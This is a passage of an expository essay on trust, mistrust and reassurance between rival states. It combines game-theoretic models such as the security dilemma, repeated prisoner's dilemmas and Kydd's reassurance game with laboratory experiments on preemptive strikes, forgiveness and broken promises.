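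Two assumptions make the version with turns more hopeful than some real rivalries justify. First, the side that moves second can always retaliate, whereas in Schelling's example a burglar who is killed cannot. The result therefore applies better to arms purchases, sanctions or mobilisation than to a surprise attack that disarms the victim. Second, bad states never show restraint, so one clear act of restraint proves that a state is benign. In a real rivalry, a patient aggressor would behave well until it was ready to attack.

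### How many conflicts are tragic?

Writers in this field call a conflict *tragic* when both sides would have preferred peace and fought only out of fear. They disagree about how common such conflicts are. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, argues that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was untrustworthy. He also derives a general result that tragic spirals are likely to be "a small proportion of observed conflicts" (quoted in Acemoglu and Wolitzky), especially as states become better informed.

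Suppose that in the game with turns, one state in five is bad and states misread restraint one time in ten. Out of a hundred pairs, 36 include at least one bad state, and all 36 end in hostility. About six of the other 64 pairs, in which both states are benign, also end in hostility. So about 15 per cent of the conflicts are tragic. If states misread restraint only one time in a hundred, the share drops below 2 per cent.

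If Kydd is right about the Cold War, Western acts that damaged Soviet trust probably did less harm than many critics supposed, because a state that the model calls "bad" is aggressive however much it trusts its rival. But the two blocs never fought each other directly, so the Soviet Union was "bad" only if aggression includes things like arming and subversion. A state that is hostile but can be deterred fits neither of the model's two types.

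A particular act can also be dangerous even if only a small share of past conflicts were tragic. Kydd's result describes the conflicts that happen, most of which begin with a state that wanted one, but North's ministers need to know what will happen if they push a possibly benign South over the threshold. If South is 80 per cent likely to be benign and a seizure would make even a benign South strike, the resulting conflict has an 80 per cent chance of being tragic.

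The share also grows if mistrust starts high. Suppose that two states in five are bad and everyone knows it. With simultaneous moves and a threshold of one third, every pair fights, including the 36 in every hundred that consist of two benign states. In Kydd's model, states receive some evidence about each other before they choose, and good evidence would keep many of these benign pairs from fighting. How often tragic conflict occurs therefore depends on how good that evidence is, and governments have reason to hide much of it.

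Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that Kydd's result holds for a single encounter but can fail when encounters repeat. In one of their repeated models, each of two groups remembers only the other's latest act. As misreadings become rarer, tragic conflicts begin less often but last longer, because an apparent strike is stronger evidence of bad intent when mistakes are rare. Even when misreadings are extremely rare, two benign groups spend a substantial share of their time in conflict. The two results are compatible, since a few unwanted conflicts could take up much of history if they lasted long enough.

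### First strikes in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from the historical record whether a government attacked out of fear or ambition, partly because ambitious governments often claim they acted out of fear. In a laboratory, experimenters can remove the fear and see who still attacks.

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) used a simple game to test whether people attack out of fear. Two strangers at separate computers each had 1,500 yen and a button. If neither pushed it within a minute, both kept their money. The first to push lost 100 yen, while the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer push. Almost half the players pushed, even though nobody could make money by doing so. In another condition, only one player in each pair had a working button and so had no attack to fear, and only 1 of these 26 players pushed it.

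If both players are equally likely to be faster, a player who cares only about money should push when the chance that the other will push is more than 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent. This is the mistrust threshold calculated from the game's payoffs. Hardly anyone pushed without a reason to be afraid, so most of the danger to each player was that the other would push out of fear, as with Schelling's burglar.

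*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a repeat of the experiment with 176 students at Hokkaido University and a smaller possible loss. Thirty-four of them (19 per cent) attacked by pushing the button. They had been more worried beforehand that their partner would push it first, rating their concern at 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 3.7 for the others. Only 5 of the 176 said they would be more satisfied with a successful attack than with mutual restraint, and half of the attackers said they would have preferred mutual restraint. The experimenters had sorted the students into two groups by their taste in paintings, and the students attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own.

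*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports a third version, in which 399 students played either alone or in groups of three. The table compares the games between two individuals.

| Experiment | Kept if nobody attacks | Left after attacking first | Left after suffering an attack | Fear needed to justify attacking | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
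| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | about 50%, then 30% in a second study |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 yen | 400 | 100 | 40% | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases* | 1,000 yen | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

Players attacked about twice as often in the game that Mifune and colleagues ran as in the 2017 game. If they were working out the threshold, they should have attacked least in the Mifune game, where an attack takes the most fear to justify. The attack rates seem to follow the share of a player's money at risk, which was four-fifths in the Mifune game, two-thirds in the first game and half in the 2017 game. People may be responding more to how much they could lose than to whether the odds justify a strike. This is only a guess, because the three procedures differed in other ways, but it would mean that frightened people attack at levels of mistrust where the model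 still allows peace.

Governments usually decide in groups, and the group results in Mifune and colleagues are worrying. The researchers expected people to attack groups more often, because people tend to see groups as more aggressive. Instead, the attack rate roughly doubled when a group of three faced a single person, and it stayed near 40 per cent when two groups faced each other. One explanation is that a group stood to lose 1,200 yen in total and the individual only 400. Another is that the groups expected a lone opponent to be very afraid of them and therefore likely to attack. But the lone players were no more aggressive than people facing another individual.

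These games last a minute or less, and the players have no history together. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a longer game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round a player can "deactivate" the other, who loses all past earnings and most future ones and can't retaliate. The researchers found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it, and in some conditions up to 80 per cent of them deactivated the other player. The researchers also found that mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility. None of these experiments tests whether a lesser wrong leads to suspicion and then to attack. They support only the last step, that fear alone can make people attack someone who has no reason to attack them.

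Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added an arms race. Their 228 participants earned a few Australian dollars a round and could spend one dollar on a "rocket". For $1.50, the player with more rockets could wipe out the other's past earnings and 90 per cent of their future earnings. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined them both. Players who cared only about money and expected the same of each other would never have armed or attacked.

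| Condition | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start equal and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Both start equal, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

The differences fit the model fairly well. Strikes became rare when the rockets were hidden, because striking first was risky when the attacker might turn out to be the weaker side. When one player had a small permanent advantage, that player could strike safely in the opening round, and nine of the thirty players with the advantage did so. But fear does not explain every attack, since three players in the first condition struck in the final round, when they had nothing left to protect themselves from.

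In the trading condition, the two players could also bargain over seven dollars each round until one of them struck. If they agreed on a split, they received their shares instead of their ordinary earnings for the round, which together were always less than seven dollars. The chance to trade made peace more valuable, which raises the mistrust threshold, and the share of pairs in which someone struck fell from 70 to 27 per cent. Players who could trade still spent about as much on rockets as those who could not.

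## What is lost when the parties expect to deal with each other again?

A benign government in the security dilemma would rather keep the peace than win by surprise. Many governments are less scrupulous and would exploit a cooperative neighbour if they never had to deal with it again. They may still cooperate because they will deal with that neighbour next year, and it can retaliate. If they commit a hostile act, they lose the cooperation they would otherwise have had in later years.

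Suppose North and South play this prisoner's dilemma every year, perhaps over trade or a shared river:

| | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the payoff for exploiting a cooperator T, for temptation (here 5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating while the other party defects (0).

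Let South use a strategy called *grim trigger*: it cooperates until North defects once, and then defects forever. If North always cooperates, it gets 3 a year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects now, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So even a purely selfish North will cooperate if next year matters to it at least half as much as this year. South's trust then depends partly on how much South thinks North cares about the future. If North does something that suggests it has given up on the relationship, South may trust it less, even if South never thought North was kind.

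The *folk theorem* generalises this. If the players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself (here 1 a year) can be an equilibrium. That includes 3 each, but also an arrangement in which North exploits South every other year, because South then averages 1.5, still more than 1. Mutual defection forever is always an equilibrium too. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches".

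### The price of a relationship

Mutual cooperation gives North 2 more per year than mutual defection. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, North loses 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 if cooperation ends permanently, valued at the first year without it. If cooperation stops for five years, North loses about 8. If South's retaliation starts next year, the permanent loss is worth 18 today, compared with the 2 that North gains by defecting.

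Now suppose each year there is a 30 per cent chance of a breakdown that nobody can prevent. For example, a war between two larger powers might draw both countries in, however they had treated each other. North will get next year's cooperation only if the relationship survives, so δ falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The permanent loss falls to 2/0.37, or about 5.4.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | δ | Cost of losing cooperation from this year on | Cost of losing it from next year on | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? |
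|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 20.0 | 18.0 | yes |
| 10% | 0.81 | 10.5 | 8.5 | yes |
| 30% | 0.63 | 5.4 | 3.4 | yes |
| 60% | 0.36 | 3.1 | 1.1 | no |
| 100% | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | no |

In the repeated game, the more likely a breakdown is, the less future cooperation North can lose by defecting. Once the yearly chance of a breakdown passes about 44 per cent, the discount factor δ is below 0.5 and North will defect even if South would punish it forever.

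The result changes if the breakdown is avoidable. Suppose the yearly chance of breakdown is 10 per cent while the two cooperate and 30 per cent once they stop, and that both get nothing afterwards. Cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or 15.8, and mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7. Each party loses 13.1 when cooperation ends, compared with 5.4 if the chance is 30 per cent whatever they do. A minister who sees a 30 per cent risk in a bad year and assumes it was always that high will underestimate the value of good relations by more than half.

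All of this depends on South being willing to retaliate. If South would keep cooperating whatever North did, North could seize the terminal without losing any future cooperation. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, modeled the security dilemma as a repeated game in which states decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state fears falling behind but also fears setting off an arms race, and the second fear can restrain even aggressive states. Balsgaard suggests that this helps explain why so few countries acquired the bomb after 1945. In the model, peaceful cooperation becomes less likely when a larger share of states would never arm, because an aggressive state then has less retaliation to fear.

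### How much trust does cooperation need?

North doesn't know that South is using grim trigger. South might simply defect every year. If these are the only two strategies either side considers, and δ is 0.9, the whole future of the relationship becomes a single game with these payoffs:

| | South uses grim trigger | South always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **North uses grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
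| **North always defects** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has turned into an assurance game. If x is the probability that South will use grim trigger, North should cooperate when 30x + 9(1 − x) is at least 14x + 10(1 − x), which means x must be at least 1/17, or about 6 per cent. The threshold is low because North risks only one point by cooperating with a defector for a year, and stands to gain sixteen if South uses grim trigger. If δ is 0.63, the threshold is 42 per cent.

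In the terminal example, the seizure cut South's trust from 60 per cent to 27. If that trust is South's estimate that North will return cooperation, South should keep cooperating after the seizure if the future is long, but stop if it is short. A long future therefore increases what the parties lose if cooperation ends, but makes suspicion alone less likely to end it. It may also lead the parties to bargain harder over terms. South's reasons to keep cooperating despite its suspicion don't help North if South treats the seizure itself as the defection that triggers permanent punishment.

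Experiments support both the condition on δ and the importance of trust. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, a roll of a die after each round decided whether the game would continue. The students cooperated 9 per cent of the time when the game always ended after one round, 27 per cent when the chance of another round was a half, and 37 per cent when it was three-quarters.

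The experiment also compared two similar sets of payoffs. By the formula above, mutual cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.54 with the first set and 0.45 with the second. When the chance of another round was a half, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. This is a large response to a small change, although most rounds failed to reach mutual cooperation even with the second set, where it was an equilibrium.

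Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| | First game | Seventh game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% |
| Cooperation pays even if the other player is only 50% likely to use grim trigger | 54% | 56% |

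Cooperation was most common in games where players needed very little trust for it to be worthwhile. It remained very low in one game where a player who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation would have gained them, even though mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. People seem to consider what will happen to them if they are wrong about the other player.

Players also need practice before the prospect of future rounds makes them much more cooperative. Using the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the effect of raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 per cent. Cooperation in the opening round would rise by 13 percentage points in players' first game and by 61 in their fifteenth. Governments rarely get fifteen practice relationships, so they may give the future less weight than the theory implies they should. Players were also 12 percentage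 points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their last one had opened by cooperating, so a defection can do some harm to the other player's next partner as well.

### When everyone knows the last round

If North and South both know their relationship will end in exactly ten years, both will defect in the tenth year because neither can punish the other later. Since both expect that defection whatever they do, they have no future cooperation to protect in the ninth year and will defect then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year, and so on back to the present. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*, and it shows that the only equilibrium is defection in every year.

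A relationship with a 30 per cent chance of breaking down each year lasts only about three years on average, but cooperation can survive because no year is certain to be the last. In theory, a fixed end destroys cooperation even if it is ten years away. By this reasoning, cooperation should collapse as soon as both governments become convinced that war will begin on a particular date.

In experiments since the one at RAND in 1950, people have cooperated in games with a known end. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson suggested in 1982 that this happens because players who are unsure of each other's type can have good reason to cooperate for some of the game (summarised in Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*).

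In a simplified version, suppose North thinks South either plays *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move, or always defects. North plans to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but to stop cooperating earlier if South defects. With n rounds left and no discounting, this plan beats constant defection if the chance that South plays tit-for-tat is above 1/(2n − 1). That chance must exceed one third with two rounds left, but only about 5 per cent with ten.

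A selfish South has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since North will cooperate as long as it thinks South might be playing that strategy. Defecting early would reveal that South is selfish and end an arrangement that profited both. Trust is therefore valuable even when the end is fixed, and the more rounds remain, the more a party can lose by damaging it.

The experiments suggest that cooperation declines gradually when players know which round will be the last. Dal Bó compared games of exactly four rounds with games that had a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round, decided by the roll of a die, and so also lasted four rounds on average. In the first round, 35 per cent of players cooperated in the fixed-length games and 46 per cent in the die games. By the fourth round, the figures were 11 and 35 per cent. In the same experiment's single-round games, the rate was also about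 11 per cent.

Embrey and colleagues combined data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and then ran their own. In games of eight or ten rounds, players learned to cooperate up to some chosen round and then defect. With experience they chose an earlier round, so cooperation was unravelling even though they cooperated more in the opening round. In simulations based on the players' learning, some cooperation survived even after very long practice when the payoffs favoured it. In a newer experiment, reported in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected the other to do. The players' beliefs were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently when the game had a known end.

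A fixed date for a conflict is probably less destructive than backward induction implies, at least while the date is far off. The danger grows as the date approaches and as governments get better at anticipating each other's final betrayal.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Grim trigger works badly when people make mistakes. If each side accidentally defects one year in twenty, only about 90 per cent of years pass without an accident. The first accident ends cooperation for good, unless the parties can rebuild trust with a costly signal. Accidents therefore reduce δ from 0.9 to about 0.81, just as an unavoidable breakdown would.

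Tit-for-tat is less severe, but it can turn one mistake into a feud. If North defects by accident, South copies it the next year, North copies South the year after, and they take turns exploiting each other until another accident interrupts them. Each then averages 2.5 a year instead of 3. A *generous* version of tit-for-tat avoids this by leaving some defections unpunished.

Too much generosity invites abuse, and the limit depends on δ. Suppose North ignores a share f of South's defections and answers the rest by defecting for one year, while South cooperates to make amends. By defecting once, South gains 2 now and loses 3 next year with probability 1 − f. Leaving accidents aside, the defection doesn't pay as long as

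δ × 3 × (1 − f) ≥ 2

With δ at 0.9, North can forgive about a quarter of defections. With δ at 0.63, it cannot safely forgive any. Even certain retaliation reduces South's payoff by only 1.89, which is too little to deter it, so North would have to threaten a longer punishment. So when an unavoidable breakdown is likely, the parties lose less by quarrelling, but they can also safely forgive fewer defections.

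Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people handle accidental moves in repeated games. They recruited 384 people at Harvard for games in which each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players could see their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Players cooperated between 49 and 61 per cent of the time in versions where cooperation was an equilibrium, and 32 per cent where it was not.

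Players were much slower to punish when accidents were possible than in games without them. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated in the next round 63 to 77 per cent of the time in the versions that supported cooperation, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without accidents. Once cooperation had broken down, they tried it again in 18 to 33 per cent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without accidents. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and some said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. The most successful strategies were lenient in this way.

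A few accidents did little harm to cooperation. When cooperation was most profitable, players cooperated 78 per cent of the time without accidents, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Which rules people follow is less clear. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a strategy they call "Payback" accounts for most of the play that had looked like tit-for-tat. Unlike tit-for-tat, Payback can be part of an equilibrium.

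These players were strangers who knew exactly how often accidents happened. South would have to guess whether a reckless colonel was responsible for a raid on the terminal, and North would have good reason to blame the colonel even if the cabinet had ordered it. The rate of forgiveness in the laboratory may therefore be too high for governments. Still, it suggests that a single ambiguous act need not end a profitable relationship.

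Trust can also spare the parties the effort of checking on each other. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as this reduced monitoring in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. In their simulations, a trusting player watches its partner every round until it has seen enough cooperation, then checks only occasionally. This saves effort, and the player misses some accidental defections that would have started a feud. Trust helps cooperation most when the temptation to defect is strong. But a partner may behave well only until the checks become rare.

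If inspections reduce North's payoff by 0.2 a year and trust lets it skip four out of five, losing that trust reduces its payoff by 0.16 a year, or 1.6 in total with δ at 0.9. That loss is small compared with the 20 at stake if cooperation ends, but North may bear it even after an incident that both sides forgive.

### Who knows that there was a mistake?

Participants in the Harvard experiment learned when the computer had reversed their move, but a government usually does not know when a rival has misread it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how much this matters with a repeated version of the security dilemma described earlier, in which the two states take turns moving first.

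In the earlier case, mistrust is 0.2 on both sides and a state mistakes restraint for a strike one time in ten. The side that moves first holds back as long as its mistrust is below 0.44. In the first round, North holds back, but South thinks it has seen a strike. South's mistrust rises from 0.2 to 0.71, so it strikes back, and it strikes again when its turn comes to move first.

If misreadings are public, North knows what South thinks it saw. North learns nothing bad about South from South's strikes, because a benign South would have struck too. So North holds back on its next turn, and nine times in ten South sees this correctly. Since bad states in this model never hold back, South now knows that North is benign, and the conflict ends. If South misreads North again, North can keep trying, so the probability that two benign states reach lasting peace approaches certainty over time.

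If misreadings are private, North sees only that South has struck. South may be bad, it may have misread North, or North may be misreading South. North's mistrust rises to 0.57, above the threshold, so it strikes on its next turn. After that, both sides strike whether they are benign or bad, so neither learns anything from the other's conduct. One misreading in the first round has caused permanent conflict between two states that wanted peace.

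The permanence depends on assuming that the governments care only about the current round. A patient North should probably test South again. On these numbers, holding back once more instead of striking would lower North's average payoff in that round by 0.22. But it would have a 39 per cent chance of restoring peace, and with δ at 0.9, peace in all the later rounds is worth 9. A government that remembers how the quarrel began, and suspects a misunderstanding, therefore has a strong reason to risk one more conciliatory act.

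In the short-memory model described earlier, conflicts come in cycles instead. After enough rounds, even two benign states would probably have fought by accident, so a fight is little evidence about the other side's character. A benign government then tries peace again, which lasts until the next misreading.

With the same numbers, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas imply a fresh start every four rounds and conflict between two benign states about 23 per cent of the time. If misreadings are a tenth as frequent, fresh starts come every thirty rounds and conflict falls to about 14 per cent of the time, close to its lower limit of about 13 per cent.

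Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this cycle to the civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives. The two parties fought wars in 1851 and 1854, and five more by 1902. After about four decades of relative peace, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off La Violencia. The Conservatives took the riots that followed in Bogotá for a Liberal move against them. The parties agreed to share power in 1957. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez helped arrange this, so peace probably did not come because the two sides had softened. The history fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the Conservatives also feared that the Liberals were becoming popular enough to exclude them from power for good.

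## How long does the damage last, and can it be repaired?

With δ at 0.9, North loses about 8 if South stops cooperating for five years, and 20 if South never cooperates again. The cost of seizing the terminal therefore depends heavily on how long South stays suspicious, and so does the added risk of war. Suppose the seizure raises the yearly chance of war from 2 to 5 per cent until South's trust recovers. A war in that period becomes 11 percentage points more likely if recovery takes four years, and 30 points more likely if it takes nineteen.

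### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In the original example, 10 per cent of benign neighbours and 40 per cent of hostile ones would seize the terminal, so a seizure cut South's trust from 60 per cent to 27. Restraint is fairly weak evidence, because 90 per cent of benign neighbours would leave the terminal alone but so would 60 per cent of hostile ones, who may just be waiting for a better moment. It would raise South's trust only from 60 per cent to 69.

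If North has one chance a year to seize the terminal again and doesn't take it, South's trust will return to 60 per cent after four years. If the seizure also broke a promise, South's trust fell to 7 per cent, and North will have to renew the promise and keep it for seven years to bring trust back to 60 per cent.

Trust recovers much more slowly if hostile neighbours seldom do anything hostile. Suppose only 10 per cent of hostile neighbours and 2 per cent of benign ones would seize the terminal in a given year. A seizure then cuts trust to 23 per cent, slightly lower than in the earlier example. A quiet year is almost worthless as evidence, since nine in ten hostile neighbours would also have one. South would therefore need nineteen quiet years for trust to recover.

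The asymmetry depends on hostile states being able to pose as benign ones, a possibility Acemoglu and Wolitzky exclude from their model. To rebuild trust faster than time alone would, a benign government has to do something a hostile one would be unwilling to imitate.

### When a concession is believable

Kydd's *reassurance game* shows which concessions pass this test. In each of its two rounds, both sides choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A benign party has the assurance-game payoffs given earlier: 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting a cooperator, −1 for being exploited and 0 if both defect. A hostile party has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, which are the same except that it gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for exploiting a cooperator. The first round is a trial, with all payoffs multiplied by a number α, so if α is 0.2, the trial has a fifth of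 the stakes of the second round.

Suppose both sides start with the same trust, t, and each treats cooperation in the trial as proof that the other is benign. A benign party that cooperates in the trial expects α(3t − 1) from it and 2t from cooperating with a benign partner in the second round. If it defects in the trial, it expects αt from it and nothing after that. A hostile party that poses as benign expects α(2t − 1) from the trial and 2t from betraying a benign partner in the second round. If it defects in the trial, it expects 2αt from it and nothing after that.

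With trust at one third, the totals are as follows.

| Stakes of the trial (α) | Benign party: cooperate / defect | Hostile party: cooperate / defect | Who wants to cooperate in the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.60 / 0.13 | both types |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 | only the benign |
| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 | neither type |

When little is at stake in the trial, a hostile party will give up a small gain now for the chance of a large one later, so its partner can't treat cooperation as proof of good intentions. When the stakes are too high, even a benign party is afraid to go first. In between, only the benign party cooperates, so cooperation shows which type a party is. This middle range exists because both types lose equally when a partner exploits them, but only the hostile type gives up a gain by not exploiting its partner. Kydd states more generally that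 reassurance is possible if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

With these payoffs, the trial separates the types when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

and there is no upper limit once trust reaches one half. Above that level, a benign party would be willing to cooperate in the second round even if the trial had taught it nothing.

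| Trust at the start | Smallest trial that a hostile party won't imitate | Largest trial that a benign party will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (after the broken promise) | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 27% (after the seizure) | 0.54 | 1.17 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | no limit |

The range becomes very narrow but never closes completely. Kydd concluded from his model that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", as Yoder and Haynes quote him. But after breaking its promise, North would have to find a first step worth between 14 and 16 per cent of what is at stake later, without knowing exactly how little South trusted it. South would have to take a matching step at the same time. Kydd's result is correct, but it may be of little practical help to a government that has lost nearly all of its neighbour's trust.

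The deeper the mistrust, the smaller the first step should be. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, found that small opening gestures can also build trust among more than two parties, and that when parties deal with each other repeatedly, trust can arise even if they care only about themselves.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd used the game to explain how the Soviet Union won over American opinion in the late 1980s. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) summarises and criticises his account. Kydd looked at what American leaders, commentators and newspaper editorial writers thought of Soviet intentions after each of Mikhail Gorbachev's moves. In 1985, Gorbachev proposed to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles. These proposals carried little risk and hardly changed American beliefs.

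Gorbachev's later moves changed Western views a great deal. He accepted the "zero option", an American demand that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles. He withdrew from Afghanistan, cut Soviet conventional forces without waiting for the West to do the same, and let anti-Communist revolutions succeed in eastern Europe. Any of these moves, especially the last, would have badly set back a Soviet leader who was planning to dominate Europe. Kydd found that trust rose among people ranging from the liberal left to conservatives such as President Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz.

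About four years of major concessions by Gorbachev undid much of the mistrust built up over four decades, but his case doesn't fit Kydd's model neatly. Under Kydd's theory, a state should start with small steps when trust is low, yet Gorbachev's small early steps did little. He also freed dissidents, relaxed censorship and let more Soviet Jews emigrate, and these reforms may have done as much as his foreign policy to win Americans' trust. Reforms at home have an advantage as signals because they don't make a country easier to invade, so a government can take a large step without first trusting its rival.

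Walsh's objection is about what the United States did after its beliefs changed. It agreed to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow, but it offered the Soviet Union and the new governments of eastern Europe little economic aid, which they arguably needed more. A single player that now trusted Gorbachev should have been about equally willing to do both. Walsh attributes the difference to domestic politics. President Bush and the Democrats in Congress agreed about political cooperation, but Bush wanted to give much less aid than they did and could block their plans. Evidence about a rival's intentions can bring the beliefs of hawks and doves closer together, but it doesn't change who would have to pay for cooperation. North could therefore regain South's trust completely and still not get its trade back.

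### The reassurance game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each of 18 sessions, players played 24 to 43 games with randomly chosen partners. The software assigned each player a benign or hostile type and told both players the chance that the other was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes of the trial ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round, where players could earn up to a dollar. After the trial, players guessed their partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how confident they were.

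The signalling worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the stakes of the trial were lowest, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in it were benign, compared with nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were highest. Cooperation also raised players' trust more when it had been riskier. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes of the trial were intermediate.

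But far fewer benign pairs cooperated than the model predicts. The researchers had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and stakes, every benign pair should have cooperated in the second round. The highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent when averaged over the three levels of trust, and 54 per cent when initial trust was high.

Low trust did much more harm than Kydd's conclusion implies. When players knew that only one in three players was benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with intermediate stakes. In theory, a trial with stakes of 0.8 or 1 should have let the players in every benign pair identify each other. Yoder and Haynes point out that the useful range of stakes shrinks as trust falls, so the result is unsurprising and does not refute the model's logic. It is still evidence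 against the idea that a well-chosen gesture can overcome any amount of suspicion.

Many players were too pessimistic. Benign players defected 43 per cent of the time even when cooperating in the trial would have earned them more on average, given how the other players actually behaved. In one condition they could expect 91 cents from cooperating and 65 from defecting. Those who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79. Practice did not change how people played.

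If governments are like these players, North can't assume that South will respond properly to a good signal. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that a cabinet might reason more carefully than a student playing for a dollar. But nobody in the experiment had wronged anyone before the game began. The players were suspicious because the software had told them the odds, and a government that remembers a seizure may be harder to reassure.

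### Lies, promises and apologies

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied trust that someone had actually broken. Its 262 participants played seven rounds of a trust game with a partner who was secretly following a script. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, which tripled it to $18. The partner then decided how much to give back. For every participant, the partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round.

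Only the messages differed. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some received a promise that the partner would return $9 from then on, some received an apology, some received both and some received neither.

Trust recovered almost completely when the partner had not lied. The researchers fitted a curve to the participants' choices and estimated that, with no promise or apology, about 89 per cent would eventually pass the money to a partner who had cheated them but then behaved well. The estimate was about 52 per cent if the partner had also lied. This difference fits the idea that people were judging what kind of person their partner was. A partner who keeps $18 might be careless or confused, but one who first promises to return $12 and then keeps $18 evidently meant to cheat.

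The estimates also show when the lie was profitable. All sums below are average earnings per round for partners who sent no promise or apology afterwards.

| | Cheated without lying | Cheated and lied |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | $8.30 | $12.92 |
| Rounds 3 to 6 | $5.20 | $3.31 |
| Long run (estimated) | $8.04 | $4.71 |

The lies gained the partner about $9.20 over the first two rounds, because more people believed the promise and passed their money. The partner then lost about $7.60 over the next four rounds. If the relationship had ended there, the partner would have come out about $1.60 ahead by lying, but one more round of losses at the long-run rate would have erased that gain. The argument about avoidable conflict has the same structure, except that a war, rather than the end of the game, cuts the relationship short.

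A promise to behave better sped up the recovery of trust but did not change the level it eventually reached. In the third round, the promise raised the share of people who passed the money by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 points if the partner had. By the sixth round, people who had seen good conduct without a promise were nearly as trusting as those who had received one. The apology had no measurable effect, but it offered no explanation or compensation. Schweitzer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which apologies and offers of penance restored cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, also used a trust game and found that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it.

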